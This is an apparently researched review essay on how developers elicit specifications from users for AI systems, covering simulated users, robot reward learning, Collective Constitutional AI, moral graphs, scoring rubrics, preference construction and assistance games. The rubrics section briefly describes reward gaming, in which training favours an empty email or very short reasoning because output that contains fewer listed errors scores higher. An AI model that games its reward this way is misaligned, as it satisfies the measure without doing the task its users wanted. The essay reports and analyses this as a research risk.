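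If the organiser has just explained her views on plus signs, she may assume that the filter handles them correctly and not test it. Her satisfaction is then weak evidence that the specification is adequate. The same problem may affect Wen and colleagues' ratings, because people who answered questions in Zheng and colleagues' study reported higher satisfaction and felt better understood by the assistant. Li and colleagues' trial avoids it because participants judged the test cases themselves instead of approving GPT-4's predictions. A developer can do the same by asking the organiser to judge each address before she sees the filter's decision.

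### When simulated users can stand in for people

Interviews with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4. For the article task, they gave it short biographies, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For the moral task, they gave it an ethical position, such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. For the email task, they gave it a formal pattern defining valid addresses.

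Procedures that did well with these simulated users generally also did well with people on articles and email addresses, but not on moral scenarios. Each comparison covers at most six procedures, so this is weak evidence about where simulation works. Li and colleagues suggest that a single description may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning. A simulated Kantian can apply one theory to every scenario, whereas most people probably weigh several considerations differently from case to case.

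Kirk and colleagues' study shows why simulated users can predict which method is best on average without predicting what a particular person wants. Their 530 participants each talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographic details and written statements about their values and preferences. In one version it held its own conversations with the chatbots, and in the other it read the participant's real ones. As a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues also checked how well each participant's ranking matched the numerical ratings that the same person gave to the same conversations:

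| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Rank agreement runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A value of 0.22 means the two rankings order about 61% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

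Yet when Kirk and colleagues combined all the rankings, the simulated scores for the four chatbots correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more. Individual errors largely cancel out in a big sample. If simulated users pick the more popular of two chatbots only 55% of the time, that chatbot will almost certainly be ahead after the study's 1,855 comparisons. Rankings are less reliable when the differences are small. The version given the real conversations reversed the top two chatbots, which people had rated almost equally.

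An elicitation policy has to discover how one user differs from another, and simulated users are weakest at reproducing those differences. They may be good enough for deciding which of two policies to try first, if the difference between the policies is large. A developer can't use them to find out whether the choir's organiser would accept a particular address.

Averaging also fails when the errors lean in one direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative and uniform, and they lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Simulated users would probably also make elicitation interviews look easier than they are, because a cooperative respondent answers exactly the question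 asked.

Simulated users err in different directions on different tasks, so a developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they underestimated how often agents would succeed with Americans on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found similarly mixed errors in design choices. The simulated and human choices had significantly different distributions in 44% of 78 tasks, and the most popular option was the same in only 53%. The simulated choices were usually spread more evenly than the human ones, but in a few tasks the model always chose the same option when people were divided.

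Some developers also train the simulated user, which makes the results harder to interpret. Montazeralghaem and colleagues tested their film interviewer only on a simulated viewer, which they had trained to answer the same kind of questions that the interviewer learned to ask. They report that this training significantly improved the results, so some of the performance they measured depends on training that real viewers will not have had.

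## What has been trained from an elicited specification?

In most of the trials with people, the answers were never used for training. Li and colleagues gave their transcripts to GPT-4 as text, and Ellis and Huang did the same with Claude. Some robotics researchers, however, turn a person's answers into a reward function and optimise a robot's behaviour for it.

### Reward functions from comparisons

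*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem that people often can't demonstrate the behaviour they want, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the movement of an arm with many joints. People also struggle to assign a numerical reward to a movement, but find it easier to choose the better of two. The paper's algorithm therefore generates pairs of trajectories (complete courses of movement) and learns from a person's choices between them.

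The reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) is a list of measured features, such as speed, and w is the list of weights this person gives them. The researchers choose the features in advance and use the questions to learn only the weights.

Suppose the choir's organiser gets a robot that puts out chairs before rehearsals. It has two features, speed and distance from the piano, each scored from 0 to 10. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on distance. Route A is fast but passes close to the piano (speed 9, distance 2). Route B is slower and safer (speed 3, distance 6). The difference in reward is

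R(A) − R(B) = 6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4

Route A is therefore better for anyone with a weight above 0.4. If the organiser picks B and never makes mistakes, her answer rules out every weight above 0.4.

People do make mistakes, especially when two options are close. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, assume that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two routes, the chance that she picks B is 1/(1 + exp(R(A) − R(B))). The table applies this to five possible weights, each with a probability of 20% before the question:

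| Weight on speed | R(A) − R(B) | Chance of picking B | Probability after she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 | 95% | 47.5% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 73% | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Her answer almost eliminates the two highest weights. A weight of 0.5 remains possible because somebody with that weight would still pick B about a quarter of the time. The answer also lowers the average weight from 0.5 to 0.24, so a planner that uses the average switches the robot from route A to route B.

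### Questions a person can answer

Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by "volume removal". As *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes it, the algorithm scores each question by the probability that its less informative answer would remove, then picks the question with the highest score. In the example, picking A removes 40% of the total and picking B removes 60%, so the question scores 0.40.

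Suppose the robot shows the organiser two identical routes. Whatever her weights, she picks each with a probability of one half, so either answer removes 50%. The question scores 0.50, higher than the useful question's score, although her answer would reveal nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that identical options always get the highest possible score under a closely related version of the rule. They think the method works in practice only because the search usually settles on another question before it finds this one.

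Even when the options differ, they may be too similar to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot whose user's preferred speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, the robot asks whether she would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Repeated halving worked for the rehearsal tracks because we assumed that the organiser could judge each one reliably, but here the user would be guessing.

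To fix this, they choose questions by expected information gain, which equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own. When the routes are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For routes A and B, the robot's uncertainty is 0.97 bits and the person's averages 0.46 bits, so the gain is 0.51 bits. The robot also subtracts a penalty for each question and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

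Bıyık and colleagues first tested information-gain questions with simulated users in four environments, where the method learned the weights faster than volume removal. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers when they could reply "about equal". The researchers then recruited 15 people for two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings.

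At the end of the two simulations, the researchers optimised one trajectory for each learned reward function and asked participants which they preferred. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory from the information-gain questions. Studies in this field rarely have the person who supplied the specification judge the trained behaviour. The test was only relative, though, so participants might have disliked both trajectories. They had also ranked the features beforehand to keep their answers consistent, which ordinary users would not do. For the robot arm, the researchers skipped the final comparison because computing the best trajectory took too long, so that part shows only that the questions were easier.

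### Rules about order

Some requirements are awkward to express as weights. If the organiser wants the rug down before the piano stool, a robot that places the stool first can't make up for it by being quick. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) express such requirements in linear temporal logic, which can specify the order of events. People often misjudge these rules when they read them, but here the user never sees them. She demonstrates the task twice, then watches the robot attempt it and says whether each attempt was acceptable.

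The robot calculates a probability for each candidate rule from these demonstrations and verdicts. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a robot setting a table has two candidate rules. Both require the bowl and forbid the fork, but the stricter one, with a probability of 0.3, also requires the plate to go down before the bowl. The looser rule has a probability of 0.7.

An algorithm then compiles these probabilities into a reward. At the end of an attempt, the robot gains the probability of every rule it has satisfied and loses the probability of every rule it has broken:

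| What the robot puts down | Stricter rule (0.3) | Looser rule (0.7) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1.0 |
| Bowl only | Broken | Satisfied | 0.4 |
| Fork and bowl | Broken | Broken | −1.0 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, finds the behaviour with the highest reward, which is to put down the plate and then the bowl. This is safe under either rule, but unnecessarily restrictive if the looser rule is right. To find out which rule is right, the robot puts down only the bowl and asks whether that was acceptable. It chooses this attempt because the answer is the least certain, with a 70% chance of a yes.

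In simulations, questions like this led to more accurate rules than the same number of extra demonstrations. A robot that learned from demonstrations alone was about as confident but more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations led it to treat habits as requirements. If the organiser happens to put the rug by the window in every demonstration, the robot may infer that the rug has to go there.

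The user study had 27 participants, who each taught a robot to set a table using two demonstrations and three questions. The robot then performed the task three times for each participant and made no mistakes. Yet the rule it ranked as most likely was exactly right for only 16 participants. Shah and colleagues measured how many clauses the learned and correct rules had in common, and the median similarity was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

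An inaccurate specification was adequate for the tests the robot faced. In one of the two tasks the fork was optional, so a robot whose specification wrongly required it would still have set an acceptable table. It might have failed if somebody had taken the fork away. The researchers also told participants which table setting to teach. This gave the study a known right answer, but it meant testing how well people can pass on a given rule, not whether questions help them work out what they want.

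### When several people share a model

Each of these robots learned from one person. A model that serves many people has no single task f to match, so somebody has to decide how to combine their answers.

Suppose three singers share the chair robot, and their weights on speed are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Two of them prefer the slow route, B, so B wins a vote. But their average weight is 0.43, which makes route A better by a third of a point. Two developers could collect the same honest answers and build robots that behave differently, one by voting and the other by averaging, so whoever combines the answers is partly responsible for the specification.

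Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with 1,002 people in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic collaborated on the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. The project builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a language model on a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares two responses according to a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and these comparisons replace human comparisons as training data.

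Participants were US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot. They asked the rest to propose rules for a chatbot, using Polis, a website where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on one another's statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. In total, participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.

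The researchers then had to make one constitution out of this material:

- They cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. They dropped the idea that AI should report illegal activity because a constitution alone could not make a model do that.
- Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other.
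- They accepted statements in order of score until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many, and they expected training to go more smoothly with a list of similar length.
- They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses.

The resulting cutoff was a score of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. A statement with 100% support in one group and 72% in the other has the same average support, but it scores 0.72 and is excluded. When average support is equal, the rule therefore favours statements with more even support across the two groups.

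*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. The multiplication only partly addresses this problem, because it protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough for Polis to identify as a group. A view held by one person in twenty in each group is not protected, and someone whose disability makes most chatbots hard to use may hold such a view.

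Merging the statements also removed information about how strongly people supported them. An idea with 96% support and one that barely passed the cutoff each got one entry. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues avoided such repetition so that no idea would get arbitrary extra weight, but giving ideas equal weight is also a choice. They considered using the scores as weights during training but decided against it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which they acknowledge needs much more human input.

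### Testing the public's model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the random seeds, so any systematic difference should come from the principles. On most tests the two models were nearly indistinguishable:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
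| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which rank models by how often raters prefer them. A gap of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53% of the time on the usual scale. The gap is only just significant, and its meaning is unclear because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in the table, while the conclusion in the discussion is that people found Anthropic's version slightly more *helpful*.

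The public model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. On political surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it answered factual questions more readily. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused.

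These differences suggest that the public's principles had some effect, but they don't establish that the model did what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether it followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, says that researchers had not yet investigated whether models follow individual principles. Paid workers from another platform rated the finished models. In Li and colleagues' framework, the study measured everything except A, the disagreement between the users and the model.

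The training set-up may also have limited the principles' effect. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human feedback, and both constitutions were applied to the same set of harmful prompts. A principle about adapting to people with disabilities has little bearing on a request for help with a crime. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the constitution in future.

### Interviews about values

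Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that statements like those on Polis are too vague to guide a model. Two that passed the vote were that AI should not give advice and that it should always do the right thing. Two people can agree with the second and want opposite behaviour. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, asks people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice.

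In one study, GPT-4 interviewed a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or asked for a time when the participant had lived by it. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. For example, a card might instruct a model to look for more experienced people in the girl's life who could help her get perspective.

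The next step was to decide which values should take priority. GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added a link between the two values for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

Klingefjord and colleagues identified the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. If one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score. As more people took part, "Informed Autonomy", the value most often voiced by women who had considered an abortion, rose in this ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the method ranks values grounded in relevant experience more highly, though the evidence comes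 from one value in one scenario.

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, but they describe two ways to do it. In the first, a program would identify the situation and look up the highest-ranked value for it, and people or a language model would rate responses by how well they follow that value. In the second, the links between values would provide preference pairs for a reward model. In their demonstration, they only prompted GPT-4 with suitable cards. They say they don't know whether users would prefer a model fine-tuned on the graph.

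The group later released a model trained on different data. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data based on the same theory of values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on synthetic conversations. Its documentation describes using a series of prompts to generate the considerations relevant to each conversation, and mentions no interviews. The model shows that values in this format can serve as training data, but it is not evidence about training on what the 500 participants said.

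The evidence for the graph comes mostly from participants' opinions of the process. About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position. When Klingefjord and colleagues ran both this method and Polis, this method scored higher on every relevant survey question. But people can approve of a process and still dislike the model it produces, and nobody has compared how much people like the models that the two methods produce.

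Participants were about equally likely to endorse a value for their chosen scenario whether it came from an interview about that scenario (38.2%) or a different one (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are less specific to a situation than the researchers hoped.

Here GPT-4 did much of the work that Huang and colleagues did by hand. It wrote the cards and the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues prompted it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who agrees may be responding to the story. They acknowledge the risk of bias from the model. Researchers could measure this bias by showing some participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If people approve of both stories, the link reflects GPT-4's writing more than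 their values.

The graph contains no recommendation for the roughly 4% of cases where participants could not agree on a wiser value. The researchers also ignored the links in one small cycle, where following the "wiser" links leads back to the starting value. Leaving a gap is more honest than inventing a consensus, but a model trained on the graph would still have to respond in those situations.

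### Scoring rubrics

More recent work often trains language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. Models trained this way did significantly better than models rewarded by a judge's overall rating, and at least as well as models rewarded by comparison with a reference answer.

If the choir's organiser wanted a model to write the weekly email to her singers, a rubric would suit her. She might give 3 points for the right date, 2 for the venue and 1 for keeping it under 100 words. A short email with the date but no venue would earn 4 points out of 6, or a reward of 0.67. This is the same kind of specification as the chair robot's reward, with criteria in place of speed and distance, so the developer could find her weights by asking her to choose between pairs of emails, which is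 easier than assigning points. *Rubrics as Rewards* suggests learning the weights as future work. It also compares fixed scoring with letting a judge model decide how to weigh the whole list, which is more flexible but gives the developer less control.

Some rubrics used for training were not elicited from anyone. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) derives a rubric of common errors from a model's reasoning and uses it to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In both domains tested, the trained model did better than one trained with a judge that had no rubric. In mathematics, it also beat a model rewarded only for correct answers. Such a rubric can describe good reasoning in a field, but not what a particular user wants. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses human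 guidance for tasks where a program can't check the answer, though an expert's standards may also differ from the user's.

The Qwen3-4B experiment also illustrates a risk that matters less when a model only reads a specification. The rubric worked best when the researchers added a penalty for very short reasoning, probably because a model that writes less has fewer chances to make the listed errors, and training rewarded it for this. An elicited rubric could have the same weakness. If the organiser lists only faults, such as wrong dates and misspelt names, an empty email gets full marks. A language model that reads her list in a prompt will probably still write a proper email, because it can infer what she wants. But training against the list will favour the empty email unless the developer also asks her what every email must contain.

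## Can a specification be settled before training begins?

If a rubric gives full marks to an empty email, the developer can easily correct it before training, but afterwards he also has to pay to train the model again. If he settles the specification first, the choir's organiser can read it, her committee can argue about it, and he can test it on a few hundred cases before anyone pays for computing time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we build a machine we cannot easily interrupt, we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

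Settling the specification early also prevents the model from influencing the standard it is judged by. If the organiser decides what a good email looks like only after the model has written some, she may accept whatever the model does well, particularly if the choir has already paid for it.

These advantages depend on the organiser being able to say in advance what she wants. Signing a specification doesn't prove that she has done so, since people overestimate how completely they have described their preferences. On some points she may have no preference until somebody asks.

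### Preferences that depend on the question

In a review of two decades of experiments, Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already had. His main evidence is that two equivalent ways of asking can produce opposite answers. In one study, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each:

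| Bet | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 chips | +9 chips |

Each person chose between two bets and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% asked a higher price for the riskier bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one.

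Someone who keeps preferring one bet while putting a higher price on another can lose money without playing either. Suppose a man prefers the safer of two bets but values it at 8 chips and the riskier one at 10. An experimenter can sell him the riskier bet for 10 chips, let him swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 8, leaving him with no bet and 2 fewer chips. Slovic reports that some participants stuck to their answers even though they repeatedly lost money this way.

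The economists Grether and Plott tried to make the effect disappear. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier studies and controlled for these in their own experiments, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes and gave the two bets different average values. They also found many reversals, so the effect is not limited to bets with equal average values.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced 90% of the reversals to the change of question and 10% to circular preferences. The most common cause was that people overpriced the riskier bet. According to Slovic, a question about money draws attention to the amount of money in the prize. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week of free films, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

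A notation that treats the user's task f as fixed has trouble when her answers depend on how she is asked. One developer might ask the organiser to choose between rehearsal rooms, and another might ask what each room is worth to her. Both could get honest answers and still build programs that book different rooms. Slovic doesn't treat either kind of answer as the true preference and the other as a mistake. The developer can at least ask for the kind of answer the program will use, which means choices if it picks rooms and prices if it bids for them.

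The experiments concern trade-offs between things people care about, such as the likelihood of a win and its size. They give no reason to think that the organiser would reject jsmith@example.com if the developer phrased the question differently. Much of a specification may therefore be stable, and the developer has to find out which parts are not.

### Requirements that nobody states

Some preferences are stable but go unmentioned. Requirements engineers call this kind of knowledge tacit. In ten years of writing the weekly email, the organiser has never named the singers who owe their subscription. If the developer asks her for the rules of a good email, she probably won't mention this one, because it has never occurred to her that anyone would do otherwise.

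An interviewer has trouble drawing out tacit knowledge with general questions. A fellow singer wouldn't think to ask about things that both they and the choir's organiser take for granted, and a stranger wouldn't know to ask about the choir's list of unpaid subscriptions. But if the developer shows the organiser a sample email that names two singers who haven't paid, she will object at once.

A sample can reveal a requirement the person already had or prompt her to form a new one, and her answer looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer can ask again later in a different form. She will repeat a settled objection, such as one to naming singers, but may not repeat one she formed on the spot.

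### What practice does to preferences

Concrete cases can also make preferences more stable. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) argues that people construct preferences when they first encounter a type of product and develop firmer ones with experience. Its example is a man buying his first pushchair. He doesn't know whether a heavy one is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer, but a parent who has owned a heavy one does.

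In their first experiment, 84 students formed preferences about something they had no experience of choosing, unpleasant noises. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points a student earned for listening, and the points determined most of the pay. Hoeffler and Ariely divided the students into four groups for a first round of 20 trials:

| Group | What the students did in each trial |
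|---|---|
| Information | Read a description of a noise |
| Trial | Read the description and heard the noise |
| Easy choice | Chose between two noises, one of which was plainly worse, and heard their choice |
| Hard choice | Chose between two noises with different advantages, and heard their choice |

Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences stabilised fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and making repeated choices also made preferences more stable.

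This supports the use of difficult cases in an interview. A question such as "Would you rather have a short email that leaves out the parking details or a long one that includes them?" may help the organiser form a lasting view, while a question with an obvious answer probably won't. Slovic reports a similar result from experimental markets, where two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. An interviewer can show the organiser where her answers conflict, though he wouldn't penalise her for it.

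However, a stable preference isn't necessarily a good one. If the organiser picks the short email by chance and then keeps picking short emails to be consistent, her answers will agree perfectly. The students also heard each noise seconds after choosing it, but the organiser may not learn for weeks that several singers couldn't find the car park.

Repeat testing at least shows how precise a specification can be. Suppose the developer shows the organiser the same 20 emails twice, a week apart, and she changes her verdict on three. If each verdict independently departs from her settled view with probability e, two verdicts on the same email differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 3/20 gives an e of about 8%. Even a model that matched her settled view exactly would then disagree with about 8% of her verdicts, so demanding a 1% error rate on emails like these makes no sense. Twenty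 cases give only a rough estimate, but they show the developer whether further questions are likely to help.

### Criteria that change when outputs appear

People may also revise a standard they have thought through once they see what a system produces. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this among nine professionals who had built products with language models. They used EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these marks and reports how closely they match.

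The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was told to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets, describe them in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks while thinking aloud.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided that most of them was enough. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Another said of the hashtag rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

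People need criteria to judge outputs, but judging outputs helps them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and infer that nobody can fully determine the criteria before seeing outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people, four of whom did not show the pattern. Most were also working on a task the researchers had given them, so they had less reason to arrive with firm criteria than someone judging outputs for a task of their own. However, the sessions were short and EvalGen made it hard to add a criterion halfway through, so participants might have changed their criteria more if they had had more time and an easier way to revise them.

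The observed changes are of different kinds, and only some of them count against settling a specification early:

- **Finding an omission.** A participant sees a new type of error and adds a rule against it. The original text was incomplete, and sample outputs would have exposed the gap before training.
- **Clarifying a rule.** One participant took "no hashtags" to mean that the model should ignore Nike if the tweet said #Nike. Another wanted the name extracted without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them a check that only looked for the symbol, which suited the second participant but not the first. Again, a few examples would have separated the two meanings in advance.
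- **Relaxing a standard.** The change from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that a list with one common noun in it is still useful. Or they may have lowered their standard to fit what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage, which is what an early specification is meant to prevent.

The study can't distinguish between these two explanations of the relaxed standard. Researchers could test them by showing the same people outputs from a better model. If people go back to requiring proper nouns throughout, they had adjusted to the weaker model.

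Shankar and colleagues expect people's criteria to keep drifting however long they spend grading, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more essays, and to courts, which never fully settle the meaning of a law. Their study was too short to test whether the drift continues. If they are right, changing the model may also change the criteria, so it is risky to reuse an old specification for a new model without showing the user some of the new outputs.

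### Systems that remain uncertain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take Wiener's warning as a reason not to put a specific purpose into the machine. They describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the two act. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

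The robot's only aim is to obtain what the human actually values, so it benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching it, although neither has learning or teaching as a separate goal. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, contrasts this with earlier methods, which learn a reward function and then a separate policy that optimises it. An assistance game directly produces a policy for helping the person.

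Elicitation before training is a special case, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model as a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to a woman and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Because it can learn nothing more, it does best by acting on its average estimate of θ.

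Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. A robot that expects her to do this concludes θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

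A sensible person may not behave as the learner assumes, because she may choose her examples for what they will teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, and the robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to be instructive than from ones that earned the most reward.

### A question that is worth asking only later

In a full assistance game, learning doesn't stop at a set time, so the robot can wait to ask a question until the answer matters. Suppose a program books rooms for a choir, and its developer can think of 100 things that might go wrong, such as a funeral in the hall or a flood at the school. Each has a 2% chance of happening once during the season. If one happens, knowing what the organiser would prefer improves the result by 5 on average. The time and trouble of answering each question count as a loss of 1 to her.

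Before the season, a question about the funeral is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which is less than it costs. A good stopping rule would skip it, and the other 99 as well. Once the hall is known to be unavailable, the same question is worth 5. Over the season, about two disruptions will happen:

| Plan | Average number of questions | Gain from better decisions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
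| Ask all 100 questions in advance | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Ask when something goes wrong | 2 | 10 | +8 |

The value of waiting depends on whether the organiser is available. For a disruption with probability p, asking in advance is worth 5p − 1 and waiting is worth 4p, so waiting is better unless the disruption is certain. If she answers her phone only half the time, waiting is worth 2p, and asking in advance is better when p is above one third. A developer should therefore settle the likely and urgent cases beforehand and leave the rare ones until they arise.

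The later answer may also be more accurate. Newman (2024), in a thesis on assistive robots, points out that researchers often collect preferences by asking people to imagine a situation. Their answers may not match what they want when they are in it, and don't capture any changes in their preferences as they work with the robot. The organiser might say in September that she would rather cancel than move to the school, but think differently in the week before a concert.

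### The costs of continued asking

Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a POMDP, the kind of model Boutilier used for whole interviews. But a program that plans for both players has to decide what the human would do for every possible value of θ. If the human has three actions and θ has five possible values, there are 3⁵ = 243 such plans for a single step, and with twenty values there are about 3.5 billion.

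*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows θ. The method still finds an optimal solution and no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) presented the first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. It measures performance by the gap between the players' results and those of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

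Practical work has progressed too. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, using a neural network to predict the person's actions and goals. People needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building with its help. A building game is much more complicated than a choice of staples, but its goals are far easier to represent than what a choir wants from its emails.

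The robot also needs a model of how the person's actions relate to her wishes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do direct harm. It proposes helping people by increasing their influence over what happens next, without inferring what they want.

An assistant can misjudge people who are still finding out what they like. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* explains that researchers usually infer preferences by assuming that people act almost rationally, even though the people they observe are often still learning. Suppose the organiser books the school once to see what it is like. An assistant that treats this as a settled preference will book the school for the rest of the year, and she won't find out whether she prefers the library.

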